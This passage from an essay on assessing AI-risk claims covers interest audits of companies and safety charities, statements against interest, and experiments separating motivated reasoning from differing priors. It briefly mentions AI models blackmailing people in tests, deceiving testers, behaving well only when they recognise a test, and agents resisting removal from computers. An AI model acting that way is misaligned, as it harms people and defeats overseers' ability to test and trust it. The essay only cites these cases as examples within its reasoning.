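| Lethal ability | In trials, AI agents keep control of computers while skilled defenders try to remove them | Defenders with similar AI reliably win such trials |
| Response | Companies keep selling a system after it causes serious harm | Companies or governments withdraw a profitable system after a warning, and keep it withdrawn |

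Each entry also needs a deadline, a named source for deciding whether it happened, and a likelihood ratio. The ratio is the hardest of these to supply, and also the easiest to adjust once the result is known. An assessor who changes it then should keep the original figure beside the new one and give her reason for the change.

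## Listing what each side stands to gain

Even after writing down a claim and what would count for or against it, an assessor depends on other people for most of her evidence. Many of them stand to gain or lose depending on what the public believes about AI. An audit of interests lists those gains and losses. It is fair only if she asks the same questions about everyone, including the people she agrees with.

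### How to run the audit

1. Choose one speaker or group and one claim. The head of an AI company may gain when people believe that AI is powerful and lose when they believe it is dangerous, so a single entry for "AI" would hide the difference.
2. Under each heading, write what the speaker gains if people believe the claim and what he gains if they reject it. His interest is the difference between the two.
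3. Give a source for each entry, such as a tax return or a share prospectus, and mark any entry without one as a guess.
4. Estimate how large each interest is.
5. Repeat the exercise for the speaker's opponents, and then for the assessor herself.

A person's financial incentive to hold a view depends on what they would earn if they changed their mind. Suppose a safety researcher earns $240,000 a year from a charity that warns about AI. If she could change her mind and earn $400,000 at an AI company, her salary gives her no financial reason to stay worried. If nobody else would hire her, she does have a financial reason, because changing her mind would lose her the whole $240,000.

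Here is a first draft of the table for the claim that superintelligence poses a substantial risk of existential catastrophe:

| | AI companies and investors | Academic sceptics | Safety organisations and donors | Critics focused on present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Doubt keeps costly rules away; alarm advertises a powerful product | Funding for ordinary AI research | Donations that depend on the danger seeming real | Grants that depend on present harms seeming urgent |
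| Career | Jobs and shares that a ban would threaten | Standing in a field that regulators might restrict | Posts and skills specific to catastrophic risk | Posts and skills specific to discrimination, labour or privacy |
| Reputation | Looking responsible | Having seen through the hype | Having seen the danger first | Having exposed a distraction |
| Group loyalty | Colleagues and investors | Fellow researchers | A close community of worried people | Campaigners and affected workers |
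| Emotional comfort | Feeling that their work does good | Expecting a familiar future | Feeling that their work matters enormously | Feeling that politics can fix the main problems |
| Political use | Arguments against rules, or for rules that small rivals can't afford | Authority that opponents of regulation can borrow | Arguments for a pause or ban | Arguments for stronger labour and civil rights law |

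These are interests that a member of each group could have. An assessor needs evidence before she attributes one to a particular person.

Feelings can also bias members of the same group in opposite directions. Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher who used to study motivated reasoning, suggests that some people want to look forward to a bright future. He thinks others are attached to a theory, a group, or an image of themselves as farsighted and unafraid to face doom.

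Money is the easiest incentive to document because, unlike loyalty to friends, it leaves financial records, and this can make it look more important than it is. Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, thinks people overestimate how much money shapes views about AI, and that a person's social group has far more influence. He has an interest in others believing this, since he expects to profit if Mechanize succeeds, but he may well be right.

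### Doubt as a political tool

In 2018 Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, analysed how people could use scepticism about superintelligence for political ends. He called scepticism politicised when someone voices it in public for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. His main precedent was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s argued that governments should not regulate smoking because scientists had not settled whether it caused cancer. The industry aimed this message at officials and the public more than at scientists. Industries and ideological opponents of regulation later used the same strategy on acid rain, global warming and the effects of industrial chemicals on the nervous system.

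Baum thought the strategy could work even better for AI. The people who know most about AI are often the ones building it, as if the agronomists who grow tobacco had also studied whether it causes cancer. Many computer scientists already doubted superintelligence for reasons unrelated to industry money, so they would be persuasive. No simple experiment can settle the question. Some of the companies involved also run the search engines and social networks where people look for information.

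Baum did not find a tobacco-style campaign in 2018. Most sceptics argued constructively, and none were paying for advertisements. But he saw hints that AI researchers had another motive to play down grand predictions, because past disappointments had cost them funding. After the critical Lighthill report of 1973, for example, the British Science Research Council slashed its support for AI. Baum also accepted that the sceptics might be right about superintelligence, and that politicised doubt could do some good by preventing harmful regulation. His own institute studies catastrophes, so the table should include his interests too.

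When Baum wrote, it was unclear how profitable advanced AI would be. The financial motive is much clearer now. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a January 2026 warning by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that there was so much money in AI that powerful people would be tempted to play down its risks. Politicians can also benefit from doubt about those risks. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes President Trump blaming "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that "won't happen", while insisting that the United States must stay ahead of China. A government competing with a rival can use sceptics' arguments even if the sceptics didn't intend it.

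Baum's comparison with oil companies suggests checking whether AI researchers and their employers say different things. ExxonMobil's own scientists confirmed climate change while the company's publicity campaigns cast doubt on it. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the tools for a slowdown. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since called for slower development too. These companies' statements may have other faults, but they don't fit ExxonMobil's pattern of public denial.

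They might fit another pattern that Baum described. He thought AI companies could express concern in order to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluting companies advertise their care for the environment.

### Profiting from warnings

O'Sullivan extends this possibility to the industry as a whole. He argues that technology leaders make themselves look indispensable by warning of extinction, justify unlimited spending by racing to build the dangerous technology first, and fend off democratic oversight by claiming a unique responsibility for that technology. Investors who think a company is building humanity's last invention may also stop asking when it will make money.

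O'Sullivan's best evidence is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board tried to remove Sam Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies set their talk of risk aside whenever it conflicts with profit. The episode shows that the board could not restrain a chief executive whom investors and staff supported. The warnings could still have been sincere, because an employee could fear superintelligence and also think the board had made a weak case for firing Altman.

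Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that the industry's calls for a slowdown in September 2026 came when opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She argues that it hardly matters what the executives believe, because talk of extinction conveniently draws attention away from harms their products already cause. But an industry with many critics nearly always has some bad publicity, so a warning will look convenient whenever it comes. Lennard concedes that AI stocks had fallen in the preceding days. This fits poorly with the idea that warnings attract investors, although share prices move for many reasons.

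According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic can profit from its safety work because that work also made its models more reliable and easier to control, and business customers want both. Fortune therefore called Amodei's January essay on AI risks a marketing message as well as a sincere call to action. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", which means presenting a product as so good that it is frightening.

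In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that Amodei's essay of 30 November 2026 asked for mandatory outside testing, and for rules that would block the training or release of models whose abilities had outrun their safeguards. Such rules would bind Anthropic, and a company whose warnings were only marketing would be unlikely to ask for measures that hurt it. A defender of the marketing theory can answer with Andreessen's complaint that a large company can afford to comply and a small rival can't. It's hard to tell from outside which explanation is right, so an assessor should give a company's warnings less weight than a disinterested person's, but still some weight.

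The argument that companies profit from fear also applies only to people with something to sell. Yudkowsky and Soares don't sell AI and want nobody to build superintelligence, so it can't explain why they are afraid.

### What safety organisations gain from alarm

Safety organisations also have a financial interest. In an online argument about Barnett and colleagues' essay, one reader accused the founders of Mechanize of motivated reasoning. Another replied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that they would probably lose this income if they announced that the risk was tiny.

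Salary claims like these are easy to check, because most American charities must publish their tax returns. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects the filings:

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Yudkowsky's pay | Soares's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $25.8 million | $6.8 million | $166,490 | $129,916 |
| 2022 | $1.6 million | $5.3 million | $188,233 | $166,575 |
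| 2023 | $1.2 million | $6.9 million | $573,477 | $206,615 |
| 2024 | $0.6 million | $6.5 million | $599,970 | $236,614 |

The reader's figures were right for 2024, apart from rounding, but they were not typical of Yudkowsky's pay, which more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. MIRI's tax return, *Form 990* (2025), confirms the 2024 totals for contributions and spending.

The filings give less support to the idea that alarm brings in money. In the early 2020s Yudkowsky announced that technical research would probably not make AI safe in time, and MIRI shifted towards warning the public. Its contributions in 2024 were the lowest in fifteen years of filings, and slightly less than Yudkowsky's pay. MIRI was living on its savings. It had about $15 million left at the end of 2024 and was losing about $5 million a year, so it would need new money within roughly three years. It therefore still has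 an interest in donors continuing to take the danger seriously.

A tax return doesn't show what someone could earn elsewhere. Soares was an engineer at Microsoft and Google before he joined MIRI, and could probably earn more by going back to industry. Yudkowsky's alternatives are harder to judge. He says a donor gave him a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his salary, partly so that he could afford to change his mind. He also says he has changed MIRI's mission twice. By his account, the first time was in 2001, when he realised that powerful AI might not be safe by default and said so to a funder who had been paying him to build it quickly.

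Barnett accepts that he stands to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky does, but replies that he was publicly sceptical of the risk arguments from at least 2023, before he planned to start a company. Yudkowsky can make a similar defence, and it works equally well for both. Money didn't create a belief that came before it, but it may still make the belief harder to give up.

Donors can also shape what a field studies. O'Sullivan argues that philanthropists in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good by careful calculation, have put large sums into AI safety, and that young researchers follow the money and prestige. If he is right, the result is a selection effect. A field funded by worried donors will produce more papers about extinction than one funded by sceptics, even if every author is honest. The number of papers would then be poor evidence about the danger.

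### What an interest changes

A person's stake in the debate is a reason to give less weight to their word, but not to arguments that others can follow or data that others can check. Judging those by their origin would be the genetic fallacy.

Barnett and colleagues argue that training an AI is more like raising a child than like evolution. Their shares in Mechanize have no bearing on whether this is true, because readers can compare how the three processes work. But if the head of Mechanize said that private tests had shown the company's systems to be harmless, readers would have only his word for it, and his shares would matter a great deal.

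An interested party can mislead people with accurate data by choosing which data to publish. For example, a company might run twenty safety tests and report only the five that went well. An assessor should therefore ask how many tests the company planned, ran and reported. A charity that collects alarming examples of AI behaviour should answer the same questions, including how often it looked and found nothing.

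### Statements against interest

Courts sometimes accept second-hand evidence of a statement that could have harmed the person who made it, on the theory that people rarely say such things unless they believe them. The same reasoning applies to claims about AI. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's AI is dangerous, and that its chief executive would admit this 30% of the time if it were true and 5% if it were false. His admission has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises her probability to 40%. If warnings also bring in customers, he might give one 40% of the time if the AI is dangerous and 20% if it isn't. The ratio is then only 2, and her probability rises to about 18%.

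Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has said that he used to resist the arguments about AI risk, partly because he wanted to feel good about his work. This is useful evidence that AI researchers can have an emotional reason to doubt the risks, since the admission reflects badly on his earlier judgement. It is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, because Bengio now has a reputation as someone who warns about AI, and people who change their minds usually find it easy to explain why they used to be wrong. Someone who had lost faith in the risk arguments could describe just as convincingly how fear and friendships had kept them worried.

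Anthropic's call for a slowdown is harder to assess because it seems to go against the company's interest but could also serve it. On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. If all the companies slowed down together, Anthropic would keep its lead.

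Most of the plan also depended on others. Anthropic would give outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops whatever its rivals did, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). The rest required the US government to let companies coordinate without breaking competition law, and democratic governments to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by one company would mainly hand the lead to others, according to The Irish Times (2026). That may be true, but the argument also allowed Anthropic to call for a slowdown without slowing down itself. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think the June proposal was genuine.

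Altman and Musk both publicly agreed with Amodei, even though they would have been stuck behind Anthropic. This counts against the theory that Anthropic wanted to protect its lead, but only slightly, because they gave up very little by agreeing on social media.

Then, on 30 November, Anthropic did something by itself. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it postponed the first stage of training its next major model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports. Listing the costs and possible gains makes these events easier to compare:

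| Event in 2026 | Cost to the speaker | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June proposal | Almost none unless rivals joined in | A reputation for caution, days after it filed to go public |
| Amodei's September call | Outside evaluators inside the company | Publicity before the share sale, and a protected lead |
| Anthropic's November delay | At least six weeks' progress on its next model | A reputation for caution, and better protection against theft of the model |
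| Jacob Coxon's resignation in September | A job at a leading AI company | Public attention |

The September call was at most a weak statement against interest, so a likelihood ratio near 2 is more reasonable than one near 6. The November delay deserves more weight because Anthropic accepted a burden its rivals did not have to share. Anthropic also announced the delay eleven days after raising $81 billion from its share sale, so it can't have made the announcement to attract buyers for that sale. But six weeks is a short delay, and Anthropic kept selling its existing models.

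An assessor should also judge the claims in Amodei's essays separately. His statement that AI is dangerous may hurt his company. In the November essay he also called a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable" and said he believed people could build AI safely. Those claims suit a company that builds AI, so the assessor should discount them as usual.

Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, gave up more by resigning than Amodei did by making any of these statements. According to The Times of Israel, he said that AI developers really do think their work could wipe out humanity before 2030. His resignation makes it hard to doubt his sincerity, and he was well placed to know what his colleagues believed, but those beliefs could still be wrong. Reporters are also much more likely to write about a researcher who leaves in alarm than about one who leaves because she has stopped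 worrying, so news about resignations gives a biased sample of insiders' opinions.

### Checking the claim from outside

Guessing at motives matters less when someone can check an interested party's claims. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the story, which made it look more advanced and more responsible than its rivals. Someone who looked only at that interest might have dismissed the claim as doom marketing.

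In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the claims about the model. It supported one part and found another unclear, so accepting or dismissing the whole announcement would have been a mistake.

An assessor can use the same process for other claims. She splits each announcement into parts, asks what outsiders should be able to observe if each part is true, looks for a reviewer who doesn't gain from the answer, and records a separate result for each part. If a result is "unclear", the evidence doesn't settle the question, so she should return to the probability she had before the company spoke, adjusted slightly for its word. Because companies decide how much to reveal about their models, a review of public evidence may miss important evidence for or against a claim.

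### Alliances across the camps

The groups sometimes want the same thing, which a table with one column per group can hide. Coxon, who fears superintelligence, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards it. Karpf, who has spent years critiquing technology executives' manifestos, also thinks that an unregulated race for customers and investors makes the worst outcomes more likely. In November 2026, people from both camps signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that criticised Anthropic.

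Alliances between the two camps are easier to explain if the assessor looks at the particular claim instead of assuming that each camp has its own interests. A person who fears superintelligence can object to Anthropic because it is building what it warns about, while a sceptic can object to the same behaviour because it makes the warnings look like marketing.

Agreement between people with opposing interests usually deserves more weight than agreement among the same number of people from one camp, but it supports only what they agreed on. If people who disagree about the risk of extinction all sign a criticism of one company, their signatures aren't evidence that the risk is high or low.

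### How audits go wrong

The most common mistake is to list only what one's opponents stand to gain. A list is incomplete if it includes the value of Anthropic's shares but nothing from a safety charity's tax return, or Yudkowsky's salary but not what the founders of Mechanize stand to gain. O'Sullivan and Lennard need entries too, though their interests don't refute their arguments. O'Sullivan teaches digital humanities, a subject that gains importance if AI is mainly a question of culture and power, and Lennard writes for a publication that asks its readers for donations.

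Another mistake is to treat any stake in the debate as disproof of a person's claims. Almost everyone who knows much about AI works on it, invests in it, campaigns about it or has a public position to defend. An assessor who dismissed everyone with a stake would be left mostly with people who know very little about AI.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the interests cancel out because everybody has one. Anthropic raised more than 12,000 times as much in its share sale as MIRI spent in 2024. That difference matters for how much publicity, lobbying and research each can buy. It matters less for how strongly money influences a particular person, since a $600,000 salary may affect someone's thinking more than an extra $100 million affects a billionaire's. An assessor therefore needs to estimate both the pressure on a speaker and his power to spread his view. The first estimate helps her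 decide how much to trust him, and the second helps her judge how far spending explains which views she keeps hearing.

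## Telling a motivated view from a different starting point

An assessor who has listed someone's interests knows what might distort their judgement, but she still has to find out whether it did. People who accuse others of bias in the AI debate usually cite stubbornness as evidence. For example, a sceptic hears that an AI model blackmailed people in tests and is no more worried, while a campaigner hears that millions of people use chatbots without incident and is no less worried. Each thinks the other's view would have shifted if they were reasoning honestly.

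### Why stubbornness proves little

The legal scholar Dan Kahan, who studies how group loyalties shape beliefs about disputed facts, explains why failing to change sides is poor evidence of bias. Someone can accept contrary evidence, become less confident, and still hold the same view because they were very confident to begin with. A campaigner whose confidence that AI is dangerous drops from 90% to 82% has roughly halved her odds, but she still answers "yes" when a pollster asks whether it is. People who have followed a dispute for years may also have already taken the evidence into account, so hearing it again shouldn't change their confidence.

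Distrusting the source of a claim doesn't prove bias either. *Reasoning about climate change* points out that when a report contradicts much of what someone knows, doubting the report can be more sensible than giving up everything else. Suppose two readers think a group of testers is equally likely to be competent or useless. Competent testers always get the right answer, and useless ones are right half the time. The testers announce that a new model is safe.

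| | Reader who expected danger | Reader who expected safety |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model is dangerous, before | 90% | 10% |
| Probability that the model is dangerous, after | 75% | 3.6% |
| Probability that the testers are competent, before | 50% | 50% |
| Probability that the testers are competent, after | 17% | 64% |

Both readers followed Bayes' rule and cut their odds of danger to a third of what they had been. Yet they now hold very different opinions of the testers, and each could easily accuse the other of trusting whoever is convenient.

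People with different background assumptions can rationally move further apart after seeing the same evidence, as Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) explain in *Change My View*. When a model passes every safety test, someone who assumes the tests work will worry less, but someone who assumes that a dangerous model would recognise the tests and behave well may find the perfect score suspicious and worry more. Koçak and colleagues found that disagreements about AI often come down to causal claims like these.

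None of this rules out motivated reasoning in a stubborn person. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* discusses Americans who still believed the 2020 presidential election was rigged after courts had thrown out one lawsuit after another. It suggests that they are better described as rational people with strongly skewed priors. That may be so, but wanting their candidate to have won could have skewed those priors.

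### A wish that works like a prior

Andrew Little, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has shown why the two explanations are so hard to separate. Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, models a person who wants to be accurate but also likes believing some things more than others. She pays a penalty for straying from the probabilities that the evidence supports, and she gets more satisfaction the more probability she puts on pleasant possibilities. The beliefs that strike the best balance are:

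> pᵢ = qᵢ × e^(vᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ [qⱼ × e^(vⱼ)]

Here pᵢ is the probability she gives possibility *i*, qᵢ is the probability the evidence supports, vᵢ is how much she likes believing *i*, and *e* is about 2.718. Dividing by the sum over all possibilities makes her probabilities add up to 100%.

If a claim can only be true or false, her odds under this formula are the objective odds multiplied by *e* raised to the power of (v for true − v for false). Bayes' rule also multiplies odds by a number, the likelihood ratio, so a wish has the same effect on her odds as an extra piece of evidence she never received.

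Suppose the evidence so far supports odds of 1 to 9 that a claim about AI danger is true. A campaigner has staked her reputation on the claim, and her wish to be right triples the odds (a difference in v of about 1.1). An analyst with no stake in the matter starts with honest odds of 1 to 3. They then see two pieces of evidence, one with a likelihood ratio of 2 and one with a ratio of ¼:

| | Campaigner with a wish | Analyst with a higher prior |
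|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1:9, tripled to 1:3 (25%) | 1:3 (25%) |
| After evidence with a ratio of 2 | 2:9, tripled to 2:3 (40%) | 2:3 (40%) |
| After evidence with a ratio of ¼ | 1:18, tripled to 1:6 (14%) | 1:6 (14%) |

The two will always agree, however much evidence arrives. A sceptic's wish works the same way. If it cuts his starting odds to a third, from 1:9 to 1:27, his estimate will always match that of an honest person who started at about 3.6%.

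In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, Little calls someone like the analyst a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent". Every motivated person in the model has such an equivalent, who holds the same beliefs after seeing any signal. Comparing how people with different priors or loyalties respond to information therefore can't reveal whether motives influenced their beliefs. Nor can anyone clear the campaigner by showing that an honest person might have reached her conclusions, because such a person always exists.

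Bronnikov (2025), in *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition*, notes that the equivalence can fail when someone cares about the shape of their beliefs rather than which possibility is true. He finds such preferences less natural, since a citizen may want to believe in peace but would hardly enjoy believing that the probability of war is 0.87. Liking to feel certain seems common, though, and Little also gives a formula for it. At one moderate strength, this preference squares a person's odds, so evidence that should double the odds quadruples them. An observer who knew the correct likelihood ratio could notice the overreaction.

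A wish that only shifts the prior also matters less as evidence accumulates. After ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, someone who began at odds of 1 to 9 reaches 99.1%, and the campaigner reaches 99.7%. When evidence is thin, though, a wish can make a large difference, since tripling even odds moves a person from 50% to 75%. People arguing about superintelligence can't count on many decisive observations before the question becomes urgent.

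An assessor can avoid part of the problem by asking about the prior instead of the motive. The analyst should be able to say why she starts at 1 to 3, perhaps by naming a comparison class or a result that others have missed. If the campaigner can't give such a reason, the assessor can leave out the extra factor of three without deciding where it came from.

### When loyalty sets the weight of evidence

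Kahan locates the bias in a different part of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio, which sets how much weight new evidence gets. A person who wants accurate beliefs should choose that ratio by standards that don't depend on what she already thinks. Under confirmation bias, she weighs new evidence by her existing beliefs, whereas under what Kahan calls politically motivated reasoning, she weighs it by her loyalties, crediting evidence that supports the view that prevails in her group.

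Confirmation bias and group loyalty are usually hard to tell apart, because loyalty also shapes what people already believe. They should be easier to distinguish on new questions, where nobody has a strong prior opinion. For example, a laboratory might announce a training method that no one has heard of. If people worried about superintelligence and sceptics rate the same technical report differently once they learn which side it helps, loyalty is a better explanation than any earlier opinion of the method.

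Wanting one thing to be true can also change a person's beliefs about things they don't care about. Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, gives the example of someone who likes a politician and reads in a newspaper that she abused her office. He has no feelings about the newspaper, but if he decides it is biased, he can keep his good opinion of her and his beliefs will still be consistent. An engineer who wants her product to be safe could come to distrust its outside testers in the same way. From outside, she would look much like the reader in the first table who expected danger and honestly came to doubt the testers because they contradicted what he already believed.

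### Switching the result of a study

Psychologists have tried to detect motivated reasoning by describing the same research to everyone and varying only its conclusion. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes one such experiment, in which Kahan gave participants a short reasoning test and told them that it measured open-minded thinking. He told some of them that people who accept climate change score higher, and others that climate sceptics do. Participants on the left rated the test as more valid when told that people who accept climate change score higher, and participants on the right rated it as more valid when told that sceptics do. The gap was widest among those who scored best on the test.

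In a companion paper, however, *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, the same three researchers (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argue that these experiments often fail to isolate motive, because switching the conclusion changes other things too, including how well it fits what participants already believed. A participant who has met many thoughtful people who accept climate change has a reason to doubt a test that ranks those people lower, even if she doesn't care which side scores higher.

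They make the same objection to experiments that attribute identical information to a friendly or a hostile politician. People may react to the name out of loyalty, but they may also use it to judge how reliable the information is. If a sceptic rates an argument lower after hearing that it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he may dislike the institute, or he may have found its earlier arguments weak.

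Another weakness of experiments that ask people to rate research is that the ratings can miss changes in belief. Tappin and colleagues describe a 1987 study by Kunda about research that linked heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee rated the research more harshly than men and other women did, but they also substantially raised their estimates of their own chance of getting the disease. The ratings alone would have suggested that they had dismissed the research. In the AI debate, someone who writes a scathing review of a paper may likewise have changed their estimate without saying so.

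Switching the conclusion can therefore establish that people judge the same methods differently depending on the result. It usually can't establish why.

### Messages with a known correct response

To decide whether someone has overreacted, a researcher needs to know what the right reaction would have been. Tappin and colleagues made this possible in a study that showed 501 Americans 16 political statements. Half of the statements favoured each party, and half of each party's statements were true. Participants first said how likely each statement was to be true. Then they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this message would be right two times in three.

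A message like that has a likelihood ratio of 2, so someone who began at 40% and saw TRUE should end at about 57%. A politically biased person would move too far after welcome messages or not far enough after unwelcome ones. Across this study and a second one, the researchers found little evidence that better analytic thinkers were more biased in this way. Better analytic thinkers also ended up closer to the beliefs Bayes' rule prescribes. This counts against the popular idea that clever people are mainly better at fooling themselves, though judging a one-word message is much simpler than judging a book about superintelligence.

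Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed an experiment that separates motivated reasoning from the effect of prior beliefs. Each participant answers a question with a number she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. She then gets a message saying that the true answer is higher, or that it is lower, and judges whether the message is true. Since she thought both were equally likely, she has no unbiased reason to trust one message more than the other. But participants trusted a message more when it would move their beliefs in the direction they wanted.

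A researcher could adapt this for AI by asking someone what share of test runs ended with a model deceiving its testers. If she answers 10%, the researcher tells her that the true figure is either higher or lower, then asks how far she trusts the message. If, over many such questions, she consistently trusts the alarming messages more, her priors can't explain the difference.

These designs give the cleanest evidence of motive, but the messages they use hardly resemble real evidence. Nobody knows the exact probability, such as two in three, that an expert's warning about superintelligence is right.

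### Changing the order

Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that most scholars now agree that in a successful test the experimenter must change what people want to believe. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tried to do this with realistic information. They relied on Bayes' rule, under which the order of the evidence doesn't affect the final belief. Multiplying odds by 3 and then by ½ gives the same result as multiplying by ½ and then by 3. Even if one fact changes the meaning of another, a rational person who ends up knowing both will reach the same conclusion in whichever order they learn them.

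A motivated person may reach different conclusions depending on whether she learns which answer she wants before or after reading the evidence. If she knows beforehand, she can skim past awkward facts as she reads. If she learns only afterward, she would have to reconsider everything, and she may have ignored some of it or be unwilling to make the effort. A difference between the two orders therefore suggests that motive affected how she handled the evidence. The test can't detect a wish that affects only her prior, and Little and Nunnari think hardly any test could.

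Their first experiment tested party loyalty. They recruited 1,500 Americans online, about equally split between Democrats and Republicans, and showed each six recent state ballot measures, such as a 2024 proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Politicians from both parties had supported and opposed every measure, so the researchers could choose which endorsements to show without deceiving anyone. Participants said how likely they were to vote for each measure. They then saw a short reason for or against it and a list of endorsements, in random order. The list showed either two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, or the reverse. Finally, they said again how they would vote.

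Participants were about 12 percentage points more likely to support a measure when their own party's politicians favoured it than when the other party's did. They also rated reasons that matched their initial view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. The simplest explanation is that they treated an endorsement as information about whether they would like the policy, though many people would call both results bias. Consistent with this explanation, seeing the endorsements first did not make them more influential. The estimated change was slightly negative, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out an increase of even one point. Participants also weren't clearly better at remembering reasons that suited their party.

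In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari left out the parties. They recruited another 1,500 Americans and asked each to write arguments about three of the measures. They picked each participant's side at random and offered a bonus for a persuasive argument. Everyone read four short pieces of information about each measure. Some participants knew which side they would argue before they read, and others found out afterwards.

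| | Party endorsements | Assigned side |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers compared | Own party in favour, or other party in favour | Arguing for, or arguing against |
| Gap in support when revealed after the other information | 12.5 points | 7.1 points |
| Gap in support when revealed before it | 11.7 points | 11.8 points |
| Change due to order | −0.8, not statistically significant | +4.7, statistically significant |

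People shifted towards the side they were randomly assigned to argue for, and knowing their side in advance widened the gap between the two groups from about 7 points to nearly 12. Different priors can't explain this, because the assignment was random.

The researchers also asked participants for their views after each piece of information. About half of the extra gap opened up while people were reading, which fits the idea that they gave more weight to facts they could use. People who knew their side in advance were also more likely to use helpful facts in their arguments. The researchers had not planned either analysis beforehand, so both are weaker evidence than the main result. Their planned test of memory found only a small difference that could easily be chance.

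Part of the order effect may have a cause other than motive. People who learned their side early moved towards it once when they learned it and again when they wrote the argument, while people who learned it late did both at once. Little and Nunnari accept that they can't prove motive causes every order effect, but they point out that earlier experiments on arguing found similar effects.

### People who argue for a living

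The second experiment should worry people who argue in public for a living. Authors, lobbyists, company spokespeople and professional critics nearly always know their side before they open a new study. The participants had no career or reputation at stake, yet an online task still affected them. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, and for strong and weak partisans, so arguing may matter more than the kind of person who does it. Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians and activists may handle information in a more biased way than ordinary voters.

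They call this speculative, and applying it to AI experts is more speculative still. The participants were members of the public considering unfamiliar proposals, while an AI researcher may have studied her subject for decades. She has more reason to care about being right, and her knowledge could weaken the effect by holding her view in place. She also chose her side, probably because she already found it convincing, and she has defended it hundreds of times instead of once, which could strengthen the effect. The experiment also measured how people would vote, which depends partly on their values, and not how probable they thought some future event was. Its results therefore don't justify subtracting five points from every campaigner's estimate.

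She can still take a useful question from the experiment, which is whether someone formed a view before or after starting to argue for it. This is why it matters that Barnett defends himself by saying he doubted the risk arguments before he planned a company, and that Yudkowsky says he changed his mind while a funder was paying him to build AI quickly. Dated writings can support such claims but don't settle the question, because a person can argue for a view with friends or online long before anyone pays them to.

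### Checks an assessor can run

Most of these experiments need hundreds of participants, but an assessor can use the same logic to check her own reasoning. Suppose she gives a 20% probability to the claim that AI will soon greatly accelerate AI research. A new trial has timed 40 researchers, half working with an AI system and half without.

**She judges the methods before seeing the result.** She asks a colleague to remove the title, summary, results and authors' names from the paper. She then writes down the method's weaknesses and a likelihood ratio for each possible outcome. Because the trial is small, she thinks it has only a 50% chance of finding a speed-up of at least 20% if the claim is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. A speed-up that large would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and raise her probability that the claim is true to about 38%. Any smaller result would have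 a ratio of 0.625 and lower it to about 14%.

Her colleague then tells her that the AI group was only 5% faster. If she was hoping for a big effect, she may now feel that 40 researchers are too few to prove anything. But she has already allowed for the small sample, so she should move to 14%.

An experiment in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?* (Lilley and Wheaton, 2024) suggests why writing the ratio first could help. The researchers told one group a fact relevant to a political opinion and asked for their opinion. They asked another group what they would think if the same fact were true. People changed their opinions less in response to the real fact than to the hypothetical one, especially when the fact was unwelcome. An assessor who first writes down what she would think if a claim were true can hold herself to that answer when the claim turns out to be true.

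A reader who already knows a study's result can still check her reaction for bias by imagining that the same method had produced the opposite result, and listing the objections she would have made. If a trial with 40 participants finds that AI sped them up by 30%, a sceptic who dismisses it as too small should ask whether he would have said so if AI had slowed them down by 30%. A concerned reader who quotes the speed-up should ask whether she would have called the tasks unrealistic if the trial had found a slowdown.

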